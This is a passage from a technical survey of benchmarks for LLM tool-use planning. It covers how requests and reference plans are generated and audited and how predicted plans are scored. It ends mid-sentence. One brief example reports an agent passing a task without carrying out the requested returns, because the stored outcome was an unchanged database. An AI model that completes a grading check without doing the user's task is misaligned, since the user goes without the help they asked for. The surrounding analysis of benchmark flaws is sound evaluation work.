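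A second common problem is joining unrelated errands with "and" in one request. This easily produces independent calls, but it tests branching only superficially because the model just has to split the sentence. The photo task is harder because both branches need the same sharpened photo.

Removing every request of this kind would be a mistake, though. Yu and colleagues analysed a large collection of user logs and found that people often put several simple needs into one message, such as finding popular films and making a survey slide about them, or checking the weather in several cities while planning a trip. A single purpose connects the parts of each of these requests, unlike the video comment or a request to sharpen a photo and order a pizza.

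TaskBench requires every request to be self-contained. This is sensible when each task is a single message, because "Put it in German" is unanswerable without knowing what "it" refers to. But the rule also excludes realistic follow-up requests, such as the same words sent just after the user has received an English caption, when their meaning is clear.

### Making requests vaguer

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each request after generating it to reduce recipe-like wording. It has 104 tasks for 250 tools on 28 live MCP servers. First, o4-mini looks for dependencies between the tools, including linear sequences and groups that can run in parallel, and writes tasks based on them. A filter then keeps tasks that score at least 9 out of 10 for being solvable with the tools, but they need only 5 out of 10 for usefulness, so some fairly contrived tasks could get through.

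In the next step, which Wang and colleagues call fuzzing, the model rewrites the request in conversational language and leaves out the tool names and the order of the steps. In fields such as scientific computing, it has to keep every number, because the task would be impossible without them. People also check that the tasks are realistic and that the tools can carry them out.

The resulting descriptions are much less like step-by-step instructions, but they still contain many clues about which tools to use. One request, for a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, is more than 200 words long, about five times the TaskBench average, and names no tools. It does mention park alerts, visitor centres, campsites, events, elevation and directions, each of which has its own tool. A model still has to find these tools among many distractors and work out that it must choose the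 parks before looking up details of each one. But it doesn't have to infer that it should check for alerts, because the request mentions them.

Fuzzing can also make scoring less fair. The tested agent receives only the fuzzy version of the request, while the language model that judges its answers also receives the original request and the dependency analysis. This extra information clarifies the task for the judge, but if the rewriting dropped a requirement, the agent could lose marks for not meeting it.

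Wang and colleagues don't report how much fuzzing changes the scores. Their only ablation tests the judging method. They have two versions of every request, so they could measure the effect by giving both to the same agents. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of MCP-Bench's difficulty comes from the wording and how much from the long tasks and the number of tools.

### Requests modelled on user logs

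Yu and colleagues base WildToolBench, a benchmark of 256 conversations with four tasks each, on logs of how people talk to assistants. They don't publish the logged messages, to protect users' privacy. They use samples from the logs as examples in prompts, and language models write new scenarios and several candidate messages for each task. Experts choose the best candidate and edit it.

The main problem the experts found during review was that the conversations were too well organised. In one, the user asked about today's weather in Beijing and then repeated the full question for Shanghai. The experts shortened the second question to "How about Shanghai?" The plan stayed the same, but the model now has to get the topic and the date from the first question.

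The later messages leave out information by giving only part of what the task needs, by using a pronoun or omitting the subject, or by relying on information from more than two turns earlier. Other messages don't call for tools, or lack a detail that the assistant has to ask for. A model can therefore get credit for asking a question, which the TaskBench format doesn't allow. This approach takes far more work than back-instruction. Nine experts needed a month to produce 1,024 tasks, while TaskBench has more than 17,000.

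Models did much worse on later tasks in a conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct tasks by position for five of the 57 models:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78 | 64 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 55 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 | 58 | 53 | 45 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71 | 60 | 51 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 50 | 45 | 39 |

Missing information probably explains some of this decline, since the later messages were designed to refer back to earlier ones. But the later tasks also differ from the first and come after a longer conversation, so the table can't show how many points a model loses because a user writes "How about Shanghai?" instead of the full question.

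Models seem to do worse when the missing information is further back in the conversation. No model reached 50% on tasks that relied on details from more than two turns back, while tasks with pronouns or partial information were easier. These tasks also differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with models having trouble finding old details in a long conversation.

Accuracy also fell as users switched more often between kinds of task, such as from a tool request to casual conversation, and some models lost as much as 30%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier behaviour influences its next response, so a model that has just made several parallel calls tends to do so again. The mix of tasks could also explain some of the fall. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 80% of the conversational tasks correctly but only 44% of those that needed several tool calls, so a set of dialogues with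 fewer conversational tasks would score lower even if switching had no effect.

The messages in WildToolBench follow patterns from real logs, but Yu and colleagues chose the proportions of the four kinds of task, making each a quarter of the benchmark. A model's average score is therefore not an estimate of how often it would satisfy the users in those logs.

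## How reference plans are checked

A language model usually writes at least part of a benchmark item, so the builder needs to check that the stored plan is right. There are three separate questions to ask: whether the plan answers the request, whether it runs, and whether its dependencies are the true ones. The answers can differ, as these versions of the photo plan show:

| Version of the plan | Answers the request? | Runs? | True dependencies? |
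|---|---|---|---|
| Detection uses the sharpened photo | yes | yes | yes |
| Detection uses the sharpened photo but also waits for translation | yes | yes | no |
| Detection uses the original photo | no | yes | no |
| "Deblur" receives a misspelt file name | no | no | yes |

The version that makes detection wait for translation is the hardest to catch, because the user still gets the right results and no tool reports an error. But the unnecessary dependency turns the branching plan into a chain, and a model that listed only the real dependencies would lose marks for leaving it out.

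### Comparing arrows and asking a critic

The check that takes the least work is a program that compares the finished plan with the sampled one. TaskBench, by Shen and colleagues, needs this check because GPT-4 writes the plan out again during back-instruction. The program rejects an item if its tools or arrows differ from the sample, which removed 15% of items on average across the three tool sets. It only catches copying errors, so an item still passes if the sampler draws a pointless arrow and GPT-4 copies it.

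A language model acting as a critic can also detect requests that make no sense. In TaskBench, GPT-4 ends each response with comments in the role of a strict teacher. The teacher judges whether the plan would run and whether it is correct, which includes having exactly the same tools and arrows as the sampled graph. This check removed 23% of items on average.

Under these instructions, the critic should reject every item that the program rejects, but the published counts show that it often doesn't:

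| Tool set | Items generated | Program rejected | Critic passed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12,217 | 1,928 | 586 (30%) |
| Multimedia | 8,904 | 1,541 | 678 (44%) |
| Daily-life services | 7,150 | 879 | 262 (30%) |

The critic missed about a third of the mismatches that a simple comparison found. One likely reason is that GPT-4 writes and judges the plan in the same response. The critic also rejected 3,754 items that matched their samples, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many of these were faulty.

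### Human review

Human experts then revised and filtered the items, leaving 17,450 of the original 28,271. If they saw only items that had passed both automatic checks, they dropped 13% of those. The share was higher for daily-life services (20%) than for the other two sets (11% each). This fits with the daily-life tool graph, which lets any tool follow any other and so has more nonsensical arrows.

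The paper's breakdown of GPT-4's accuracy by the number of tools in a plan appears to include about 700 items that the experts dropped. It covers 6,281 multimedia items, which is exactly how many passed both automatic checks.

Shen and colleagues also had a labelling team look for errors in 148 randomly chosen items. The team found 18 faulty ones (12%), with five kinds of error:

- Incomplete instructions leave out something the task needs, such as the text that the user wants a summary of.
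- Impractical instructions are unreasonable or ask for something the tools can't do.
- Mismatched parameter types give a tool the wrong kind of input.
- Incorrect parameter values give a tool an unsuitable value.
- Incorrect tool dependencies link the tools wrongly.

In the example of a wrong dependency, the user wants a more engaging version of the text "Join us for a fun-filled evening!" and some videos that match its sentiment. The reference plan expands the text, analyses the sentiment of the expanded version, and sends the sentiment label to both a video search and a rewriting tool called Article Spinner. The rewriting tool should receive the expanded text instead, but type matching allows this mistake.

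The example of an incorrect parameter value seems to result from TaskBench's own rules. The user wants to join two online audio files. The reference plan gives both addresses to a single download call, although the tool downloads one file at a time. The correct plan would call the downloader twice, but the prompt for GPT-4 allows each tool to be used only once.

With a sample of 148, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 18%. Shen and colleagues don't say whether they drew the sample before or after the expert review. If they drew it before, the experts may have removed many of these errors, leaving the final benchmark with a lower error rate than the audit found.

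Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *m&m's*, give GPT-4 fewer chances to make mistakes. They draw a sequence of up to three tools from a type-matched graph of 33 working tools and choose a real input for the first tool, such as a photo from an existing dataset. For each combination, GPT-4 writes two requests that don't name the tools. A program then writes the plan by filling in the tool names, the argument names and the references to earlier outputs. GPT-4 changes only the plan's prompts for text and image generation, to fit the request better.

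Every plan therefore has the same tools as its sample, in the same order. Three annotators still rated each of the 4,427 items, giving it a 1 if the plan resolved the request perfectly and a 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues kept the 1,565 items (35%) that all three approved. The rejected plans also matched their samples, so a match is weak evidence that a plan resolves the request.

This is partly because all three annotators had to approve each item. On average, two annotators agreed on 76% of items. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the three pairs agrees, so all three must have agreed on about 64% of items. They therefore rejected about 28% unanimously and split on about 36%. A single annotator would have accepted many items that another would have rejected.

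All the plans in m&m's are sequential, so the annotators never had to judge whether two branches were really independent.

### Running the plan

Ma and colleagues describe their 1,565 approved plans as executable, but 349 of them (22%) gave poor results when run. Often a tool in the middle of the plan returned wrong or empty output. For example, a question-answering tool might return an empty string, leaving the next tool without input. Human reviewers can easily miss this because the plan itself looks reasonable. Ma and colleagues removed these plans and another 334 that overused image generation, leaving 882 for their experiments.

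A run without errors is weak evidence that a plan is correct, because a tool may accept the wrong input. An image generator, for example, will accept almost any text, including a sentiment label. Ma and colleagues report how often models' plans run without errors, but point out that this doesn't measure correctness.

Comparing the result with a stored answer is a stronger check, provided the stored answer is right. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts reviewed an agent's work on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%), with rates from 9.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench. Many disagreements came from overly strict comparisons or unreliable LLM judges, but some came from wrong reference answers. In one task, the user cancels two flight reservations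 and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 ($402 + $306) but failed because the stored answer, $1,628, included the cancelled flights.

A stored outcome can also be too easy to reach. In another task, the user wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The stored outcome was an unchanged database, and the benchmark didn't explicitly require a return, so the agent passed.

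Even a perfect check of the outcome can't reveal an unnecessary wait. The photo plan, for example, gives the same result whether or not detection waits for translation.

### Changing the order of the calls

The direct way to test a dependency is to break it and see whether anything goes wrong. Chen and colleagues do this for PeakBench, which they released in August 2026:

1. A program samples from about 1,200 MCP tools, and a language model writes a request that needs the chosen tools.
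2. The builders run the calls in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record which calls use the outputs of earlier ones.
3. They run the calls in different orders and watch for failures, such as a missing input.
4. From these observations, they work out which calls must come first and which can run at the same time.

The photo task shows why this works. As noted earlier, only three of its 24 possible orders succeed:

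- deblur, caption, translate, detect objects
- deblur, caption, detect objects, translate
- deblur, detect objects, caption, translate

One call has to precede another if it does so in every order that works. In the notation from earlier, where R⁺ contains every pair of calls joined by a route along the arrows,

R⁺ = { (u, v) : u comes before v in every successful order }

"Caption" comes before "translate" in all three orders, so "translate" depends on it. "Detect objects" comes before "translate" in two orders and after it in one, so neither depends on the other. Comparing the orders exposes the false dependency that human review and a normal run can miss.

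Trying every order is impractical for long workflows. PeakBench's workflows have up to 15 calls, which can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders. Chen and colleagues don't say how many orders they tried. In principle, a builder can test each call with one run by moving it to the end and seeing which other calls fail. For example, if "caption" goes last, "translate" fails because it has no text, while deblurring and detection still work. A workflow with 15 calls would need 15 extra runs, as long as every failure is visible.

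The successful orders don't always determine the arrows. In the earlier "print" example, "deblur" would always come before "print" even if "print" needed only the caption. The recorded inputs show that "print" also used the photo.

To check PeakBench's method, annotators worked out the best structure for each of about 100 workflows, using the request, the tool descriptions and the record of the run. About 94% of PeakBench's structures matched theirs. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 3% and 12%. This rate isn't directly comparable with TaskBench's 12%, which includes faulty requests and inputs as well as wrong dependencies.

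The errors may also be concentrated in the longest workflows. PeakBench has 150 easy workflows with 2 to 4 calls, 100 medium ones with 5 to 8, and 50 hard ones with 10 to 15. A representative sample of 100 would include about 17 hard workflows. If all six mismatches were among those 17, about a third of the structures for hard workflows would be wrong. Chen and colleagues don't break down the result by difficulty.

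According to PeakBench, each workflow took four to five minutes to review, which is too slow for checking everything by hand. But the benchmark has only 300 workflows, so a full review would take 20 to 25 hours. Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 hours on their audit. For a benchmark of this size, both a full review and an audit like theirs seem well worth doing.

### Dependencies that reordering can miss

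Chen and colleagues count side effects as dependencies, but the failures they describe watching for mainly involve data flow. Some orders fail without an error. Suppose "deblur" saves the sharp photo over the original file and "detect objects" takes the file name as its input. If detection runs first, it reads the blurry photo and returns a list of objects as usual. A builder could compare the outputs from different orders, but the lists might match by luck, or differ only because some tools give different answers each time. PeakBench's annotators also used the record of the run, so they could easily miss the same dependency.

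Whether two calls must run in a particular order can depend on the starting state. Suppose a user asks an agent to deposit $300 in an account and then pay a $400 bill from it. If the account starts with $500, both orders work. If it starts with $200, the payment fails unless the deposit comes first. Testing only with the $500 balance would lead to the calls being labeled independent. Repeating the test with different balances would reveal the dependency, but the builder would still have to decide which label to use. An agent that can't see the balance is right to make the deposit first.

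Running calls one at a time also can't show whether they are safe to run at the same time. The two calendar updates discussed earlier would pass tests in either order, but they can conflict if they overlap. Running them simultaneously might reveal the conflict, but only if the timing happens to trigger it.

Moving one call at a time can miss a dependency that either of two calls can satisfy. If two calls each log the user in, a purchase still works when either login moves to the end, and fails only if both logins come after the purchase. A DAG couldn't represent this dependency correctly anyway, because it can't show that one of two earlier calls is enough.

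Reordering can also produce false dependencies, because a service timeout during a test run may look like a missing prerequisite. A file left behind by an earlier run can hide a real dependency, because a later run can read the file before the call that should create it. Repeating failed runs and resetting the sandbox before each run prevent most of these errors, but a builder can't reset a live website.

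### What faulty items do to a leaderboard

Suppose 12% of a benchmark's items are faulty, as in TaskBench's audit. If a model averages a on the sound items and b on the faulty ones, its reported score is

score = 0.88a + 0.12b

A perfect planner (a = 100) scores 88 if it gets no marks on the faulty items, and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the errors. The benchmark may therefore not show differences in ability between models that score near 88.

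This limit applies only if scoring is all-or-nothing and every fault makes a correct plan look wrong. In the item about the fun-filled evening, a corrected plan would share two of its three arrows with the faulty reference. If a correct plan earned two-thirds of the marks on every faulty item, the limit would be 96. Some faults do not lower some scores. For example, a model can choose the right tools for a summary even if the user forgot to include the text. GPT-4 scored 97 for choosing the right tools in TaskBench's daily-life set, so the limit for that score must be well above 88.

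If two models do equally well on the faulty items, their order doesn't change, but a real gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.4. The order can change if one model does much better on the faulty items:

| Model | Sound items | Faulty items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 20 | 77.2 |
| B | 82 | 50 | 78.2 |

Model A leads by 3 points on the sound items, but B scores 1 point higher overall. B overtakes A when its lead on the faulty items is more than 7.3 times A's lead on the sound ones. B therefore needs a lead of about 22 points on the faulty items to cancel a 3-point gap on the sound ones, and about 73 points to cancel a 10-point gap. This makes faulty items a serious problem for ranking models that are close together, but a minor one when the gap is large.

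A model might do better on faulty items if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. GPT-4 wrote TaskBench's items and topped its leaderboard. On the Hugging Face tools, it led Claude 2 by 2.5 points for choosing tools and 11.2 points for predicting the arrows between them. A 21-point advantage on the faulty items would explain its whole lead on tools. Explaining its lead on arrows would take a 93-point advantage, so GPT-4 was almost certainly better at predicting them.

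Adding more items of the same quality doesn't fix errors in the reference plans. The Hugging Face set has more than 7,500 items, so chance typically moves a score by only about half a point, which makes a lead of 2.5 points look more reliable than it is. Repeating the test doesn't fix the errors either, but it does help with random variation, which can be large. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

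Faulty items can also distort comparisons between chains and branching plans. If 8% of chains and 16% of branching plans had wrong references, a model equally good at both could score up to 8 points lower on the branching ones. TaskBench's audit doesn't break down errors by plan shape, so the size of this effect is unknown.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to find faulty items without reviewing them all. It cites evidence that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of maths problems, are invalid, and that this can distort rankings. The method assumes that a model's average score captures most of its behaviour, and uses statistics to flag questions that may be invalid. Experts then reviewed the flagged questions and found evident flaws in up to 84% of them. In a tool-planning benchmark, an item that strong models fail and weaker ones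 pass would be a natural candidate for review. A false dependency would be harder to find this way if the strong models made the same mistake as the reference plan.

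## How a predicted plan is scored against the reference

All-or-nothing scoring is the easiest to understand, but it gives a plan with one misplaced dependency between tools the same zero as a plan with every tool wrong. Most benchmarks therefore also give partial scores, which measure how much of the reference plan appears in the predicted plan.

### Counting tools, arrows and edits

Let Vₚ and Eₚ be the tools and arrows in the predicted plan, and Vᵣ and Eᵣ those in the reference. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, for tools and for arrows:

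node F1 = 2 |Vₚ ∩ Vᵣ| / (|Vₚ| + |Vᵣ|)

edge F1 = 2 |Eₚ ∩ Eᵣ| / (|Eₚ| + |Eᵣ|)

TaskBench, by Shen and colleagues, scores both the tools in a plan and the arrows between them. An arrow counts as correct only if the tools at both ends match the reference, so one wrong tool also makes every arrow attached to it count as wrong.

A plan's score can depend on how the grader treats repeated tools. If the user also wants the object names in German, the reference calls "translate" twice. A plan that omits only one of these calls still includes every tool name, so its node F1 is 1 if the grader compares sets of names and 0.89 if it counts calls.

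Edge F1 also doesn't work when the reference has no arrows, because a correct answer then scores zero divided by zero. Qiao and colleagues add a START point and an END point to every graph in WorFBench, so even independent calls have arrows. In one of their examples, the user asks for three unrelated jobs, and OpenAI's o1 makes the second and third wait for the first. Three of its five arrows match three of the reference's six, for an edge F1 of 0.55. All three matches involve START or END, so there would be none without the added points.

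For chains, TaskBench also has a normalized edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the predicted list p into the reference list r, usually divided by the length of the longer list:

NED = d(p, r) / max(|p|, |r|)

A lower edit distance is better. If the reference is "deblur, caption, translate" and the model answers "deblur, translate", one insertion corrects the list, so the distance is 0.33. The edge F1 is 0, because the model's only edge, from "deblur" to "translate", is not in the reference. Edit distance therefore penalizes a missing step much less than edge F1 does.

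Edge F1 and edit distance sometimes conflict in ways that are hard to explain. On TaskBench's chains, GPT-4 had a higher edge F1 for daily-life services than for multimedia tools (83 against 69), but a worse edit distance (39 against 29, out of 100). This could happen if GPT-4 often put a whole block of steps in the wrong place, which makes few edges wrong but takes many edits to repair. It would have to do so very often, though, so the two scores may be computed from different orderings of the steps.

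Graph edit distance (GED) extends the idea to branching plans. It is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into the other by adding, removing or relabelling points and adding or removing arrows. Graders usually turn it into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − GED / GED_max

*OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this for a benchmark in English and Korean where a main model divides a request among specialised ones. It scores the structure of the plan separately from the details of its steps. For the steps, choosing the wrong specialist has a weight of 0.8 and giving the wrong status (such as "pending") has a weight of 0.2. Ahn, Lee and colleagues say they based these weights on intuition, with no empirical basis.

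How a grader treats unusable output can matter more than the choice of formula. *OrchestrationBench* counts a failed output as zero in its overall planning score but excludes it from the separate scores for structure and steps. On the English tasks, EXAONE-4.0-32B looks like a reasonable planner when judged only by its scores for structure (0.68) and steps (0.73), but its overall score was 0.06.

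Exact graph match is the strictest score. It is 1 if the predicted plan has the same nodes and edges as the reference (Vₚ = Vᵣ and Eₚ = Eᵣ), and 0 otherwise. Based on Shen and colleagues' breakdown by plan size, GPT-4's node F1 on multimedia plans with several tools was about 90, but only 53% of those plans matched the reference exactly.

### Three imperfect photo plans

The reference for the photo task has three arrows: "deblur" to "caption", "caption" to "translate", and "deblur" to "detect objects". Suppose a model answers with the chain "deblur, caption, translate, detect objects". All four tools are right, so node F1 is 1. Two of the three predicted arrows are in the reference, and two of the three reference arrows are in the prediction, so edge F1 is

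2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67

The plan can't run despite its respectable-looking score, because the object detector receives a German sentence instead of a photo. The chain also loses both of the reference's concurrent pairs, since detection can no longer run at the same time as captioning or translation.

Now suppose the model gives the correct plan with one extra arrow, from "deblur" to "translate". Translation already waits for the caption, which waits for deblurring, so the extra arrow changes nothing about the order of execution. Edge F1 still falls to

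2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86

A third answer contains the false dependency from the previous section, which makes detection wait for translation. This plan works but is slower than necessary. Three of its four arrows are correct, so it has the same edge F1 as the plan with the harmless arrow.

| Score | Broken chain | Slow plan | Harmless extra arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
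| Edge F1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Exact graph match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graph edit similarity | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| F1 for input values | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives the right results? | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps both concurrent pairs? | no | no | yes |

In graph edit similarity, every edit counts as 1, and GED_max is the number of edits needed to delete one plan and build the other from nothing. The broken chain scores so well because it needs only two edits out of a possible 14.

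The F1 for input values follows another TaskBench score, which compares triples of tool, input name and input value. When an input comes from an earlier step, its value is that step, so the broken chain gets three of its four inputs right. Of the five scores in the table, this one best separates the plan that fails from the two that work. But TaskBench's plans refer to earlier steps by number, so if a model lists its steps in a different but valid order, the numbers change and a grader has to convert them before comparing.

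### Comparing routes instead of arrows

The harmless arrow lowers the score because edge F1 compares individual arrows, and two plans with different arrows can require the same order. A grader can avoid this by comparing the plans' transitive closures, which contain every pair of calls connected by a path of arrows. The closure of the photo reference has four pairs, three from its arrows and one from the path between "deblur" and "translate". The extra arrow is already among these pairs, so the plan that contains it scores 1.

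The broken chain and the slow plan each have six pairs in their closures, including all four in the reference, so both score

2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.80

The closure therefore detects the unnecessary waiting but scores the broken chain higher than edge F1 does, because every call that has to wait still waits. The closure doesn't measure whether the detector receives the right input.

The same weakness appears in the example where "print" needs both the sharpened photo and its caption. If a model leaves out the arrow from "deblur" to "print", the closure is unchanged because the route through "caption" remains. The answer scores 1, although "print" does not receive the photo.

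Scoring on closures also penalizes some single mistakes heavily. A chain of ten calls has 9 arrows but 45 pairs in its closure. If a model leaves out the middle arrow, it loses 25 of those pairs, and its closure F1 falls to 0.62 while its edge F1 is still 0.94. This is arguably fair, because the second half of the plan could now start before the first half has finished.

It is reasonable to compare closures to check which steps wait for others, and to compare input values to check the data passed between steps. In the photo task, comparing inputs detects the broken chain and comparing closures detects the slow plan, while the harmless arrow lowers neither score. Only the closure comparison detects state dependencies, such as a purchase that needs an earlier login.

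### WorFEval's subsequences and subgraphs

The scores so far assume that both plans use the same tool names. In WorFBench, the steps are short descriptions, so they have to be matched before the plans can be scored. WorFEval, the scoring method by Qiao and colleagues, uses a small language model to turn each description into a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity. It ignores any pair below 0.6 and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. This lets steps match when their wording differs, but "caption the blurry photo" would probably also match "caption the sharpened photo", even though the steps are different.

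WorFEval then gives two scores. The first asks how much of the predicted order is valid. A program lists the orders that the reference graph allows and numbers the steps by their position in each one. It then looks for the longest increasing subsequence in the prediction, meaning the most steps it can keep, without moving any, so that their numbers only go up. If ℓ is the best length over all the orders, the score is

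f1_chain = 2ℓ / (|Vₚ| + |Vᵣ|)

For the answer "deblur, translate, caption, detect objects", the program must drop either "translate" or "caption". It can keep three of the four steps, which gives a score of 0.75.

The second score compares the graphs. It finds the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows among them in both plans, known as the maximum common induced subgraph. If this set has k steps,

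f1_graph = 2k / (|Vₚ| + |Vᵣ|)

The largest subgraph that the broken chain shares with the reference has three steps ("deblur", "caption" and "translate"), so the chain scores 0.75. The largest shared subgraph also has three steps for the slow plan and the plan with the harmless arrow, so they score 0.75 too. If each model lists its steps in the order above, all three answers also get 1 for order. WorFEval then gives the same scores to a plan that fails, a plan that is slow and a plan that is as good as the reference.

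Matching by induced subgraph also counts agreement about missing arrows. If a model lists the four photo steps with no arrows, the largest common set has two steps, such as "translate" and "detect objects". The graph score is then 0.5, while edge F1 is 0.

Listing every valid order can take a long time, so WorFEval checks at most 20 orders per graph. This is enough for 96% of the graphs in WorFBench, but a plan with four independent calls has 24 valid orders, and a correct answer could lose marks if its order wasn't among the 20 checked. A program can avoid this by first checking the predicted order against each arrow in the reference graph, because an order that violates none of the arrows is valid.

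### NESTFUL: matching the calls or running them

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) compares plans with a reference and also runs them, so its results show how far the two scores diverge. The benchmark has 1,861 tasks with nested calls. Of these, 1,415 are word problems from the MathQA dataset, with 40 tools and an average of 5.1 calls per task. The other 446 use Python functions, with more than 881 tools and an average of 2.1 calls per task. Every tool has working code, and the builders discarded tasks whose reference calls didn't produce the stored answer.

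Each call in a plan has a label, which later calls use to refer to its output. In one task, an artist wants to paint a circle that covers half of a square poster, 3.4 feet on a side, and needs the radius. The reference plan is:

| Label | Tool | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `var_0` | square_area | 3.4 |
| `var_1` | divide | `$var_0.result$`, 2 |
| `var_2` | divide | `$var_1.result$`, π |
| `var_3` | sqrt | `$var_2.result$` |

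The answer is 1.3564 feet. Like the id numbers in HuggingGPT's plans, the labels tell the two calls to "divide" apart.

Basu and colleagues report five scores. Two are F1 scores, one for tool names and one for input names. Partial sequence match measures how many of the calls, including their input values, agree with the reference. Full sequence match requires the entire sequence to agree. The win rate is the share of tasks for which all the predicted calls run and lead to the stored answer.

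A model could also solve the poster problem by multiplying 2 by π and dividing the area by the result. This takes four calls and gives the same radius, so it counts as a win but not as a full match. Basu and colleagues attribute the often higher win rate to such alternative routes.

Popescu and colleagues ran NESTFUL on small models in 2026 and found a gap as well:

| Model | Evaluation | Full match | Win rate |
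|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three examples in the prompt | original paper | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, three examples | original paper | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one example | original paper | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| xLAM-8x22b, three examples | original paper | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | 2026 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o's win rate is more than twice its full-match score. It reaches the right answer in most tasks, but its plan fully matches the reference in just over a quarter of them, so full match alone understates how often it succeeds.

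The choice of score can also change the order of the models. Qwen3-8B is about 4 points ahead of Ouro-2.6B on full match but about 3 points behind on win rate. The win-rate gap is small enough to be chance, though it clearly doesn't support Qwen3-8B's lead on full match.

The xLAM result is strange because a plan that fully matches the reference should always win. This may be because the matching program ignores something the tools need, such as a correct label or a number that isn't stored as text. Basu and colleagues mention labels and data types as common problems for models.

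A win doesn't prove that a plan was good either. In a separate test where models worked step by step, Basu and colleagues found that the best models sometimes used their own knowledge to do a tool's job and reached the right answer despite inconsistent intermediate steps. The true share of good plans for GPT-4o is therefore probably between 28% and 60%, and likely closer to the 60% win rate, because arithmetic problems can usually be solved in several ways.

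Name scores can also overstate how well a model plans. When Kovalenko and Redchych tested two versions of a small model on NESTFUL, F1 for tool names was about 0.4, but full match was at most 0.1%. The fine-tuned version had been trained in a simulated office, where it learned to pass on ids and addresses but not computed values. Popescu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.98 for tool names and still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. Later work, including *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), still uses the same five scores.

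### Several valid plans for one request

The poster problem is easy to score because the answer is a number that a program can check. Many other requests have several valid plans and no single correct output. Valid plans may use different tools, combine two steps into one, or put independent calls in a different order. Ahn and colleagues exclude tasks with more than one solution, which makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out many ordinary requests.

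**Several references.** A benchmark can store every valid plan R₁, …, Rₘ and keep the best score:

score(P) = maxᵢ F1(P, Rᵢ)

For a caption in German and French, the references would include the branching plan and the chain that translates the German caption into French. Finding all the references is difficult. In PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues use a program to search for all the solutions, then use these to analyse failed runs. A call counts as progress if it produces a new value that at least one valid path needs, so the model doesn't have to follow any particular path. An agent can make progress on several paths without finishing any of them, so progress is a poor measure of success. For open-ended requests with real tools, nobody can be sure that the list of references is complete.

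A grader can run a plan and check the result, as NESTFUL does for its win rate, instead of comparing the plan's structure with a reference. *TIER* (2026) uses this idea to reward models during training, without any reference plan. It checks that the tools exist, that the inputs fit their schemas, that every call runs and that the final answer is right. Any plan that passes gets the maximum reward, whatever its length, the order of its independent steps or its choice among equivalent tools. A plan with ten unnecessary calls would score as well as an efficient one, so a benchmark that uses this method needs separate scores for time and cost. It also needs working tools and an answer that a program can check. A German caption, for example, has many correct wordings, so comparing it with a single stored caption could penalize a correct answer, just as comparing a plan with a single reference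 can penalize a correct plan.

**Checking the final state.** For tools that change something, such as a calendar or a shop's database, the grader can compare the records at the end of the run with the expected ones. Any plan that produces the right records passes. This check can't assess tasks that only read data, such as the photo task or a flight search, because doing nothing also leaves the records unchanged.

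The training system EnvFactory combines this check with a reference. Xu and colleagues argue that neither one settles whether a run is correct. Independent searches can happen in any order, and a setting such as `limit` can vary without making the answer worse, so a strict comparison of calls would be unfair. Their reward is

R = α R_traj + (1 − α) R_state − γ P_length

R_traj measures how well the calls match the reference, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long runs. The weights α and γ set how much each part counts. Combining the checks reduces the weakness of each but doesn't remove it. For example, if α is 0.5, a valid plan that shares half its calls with the reference still loses a quarter of the reward.

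A language model can judge whether an unfamiliar plan would work. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives GPT-4o the request, a reference, the agent's calls and their results, and the agent's final response. The prompt describes the reference as one valid solution, not the only one. GPT-4o then gives a score from 0 to 10 and judges whether the choice and order of tools were reasonable.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests whether judges accept valid alternatives to the reference plan. Judges are instructed to look for real defects, such as a missing prerequisite or a result that isn't available yet, and not to penalise a plan for differing from the reference. Human annotators identified 54 plans that were correct but different, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on 50 (92.6%). This result is encouraging but limited, because a judge that approved every plan would have scored 100%. Over the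 whole test, which also included bad plans, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 92% of the time, while the other four judges ranged from 75% to 90%.

Agreement also depends on the kind of task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two agent runs in several settings, including complex planning, recovery from errors and refusal of unsafe requests. Performance varied considerably between settings, and no judge was best in all of them. Ahn and colleagues averaged three judges to assess input values that simpler checks couldn't settle, and measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 with human annotators. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so many verdicts must still have differed.

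*M^3-Bench* (2025) gives five reasons to avoid judges when matching an agent's calls to a reference:

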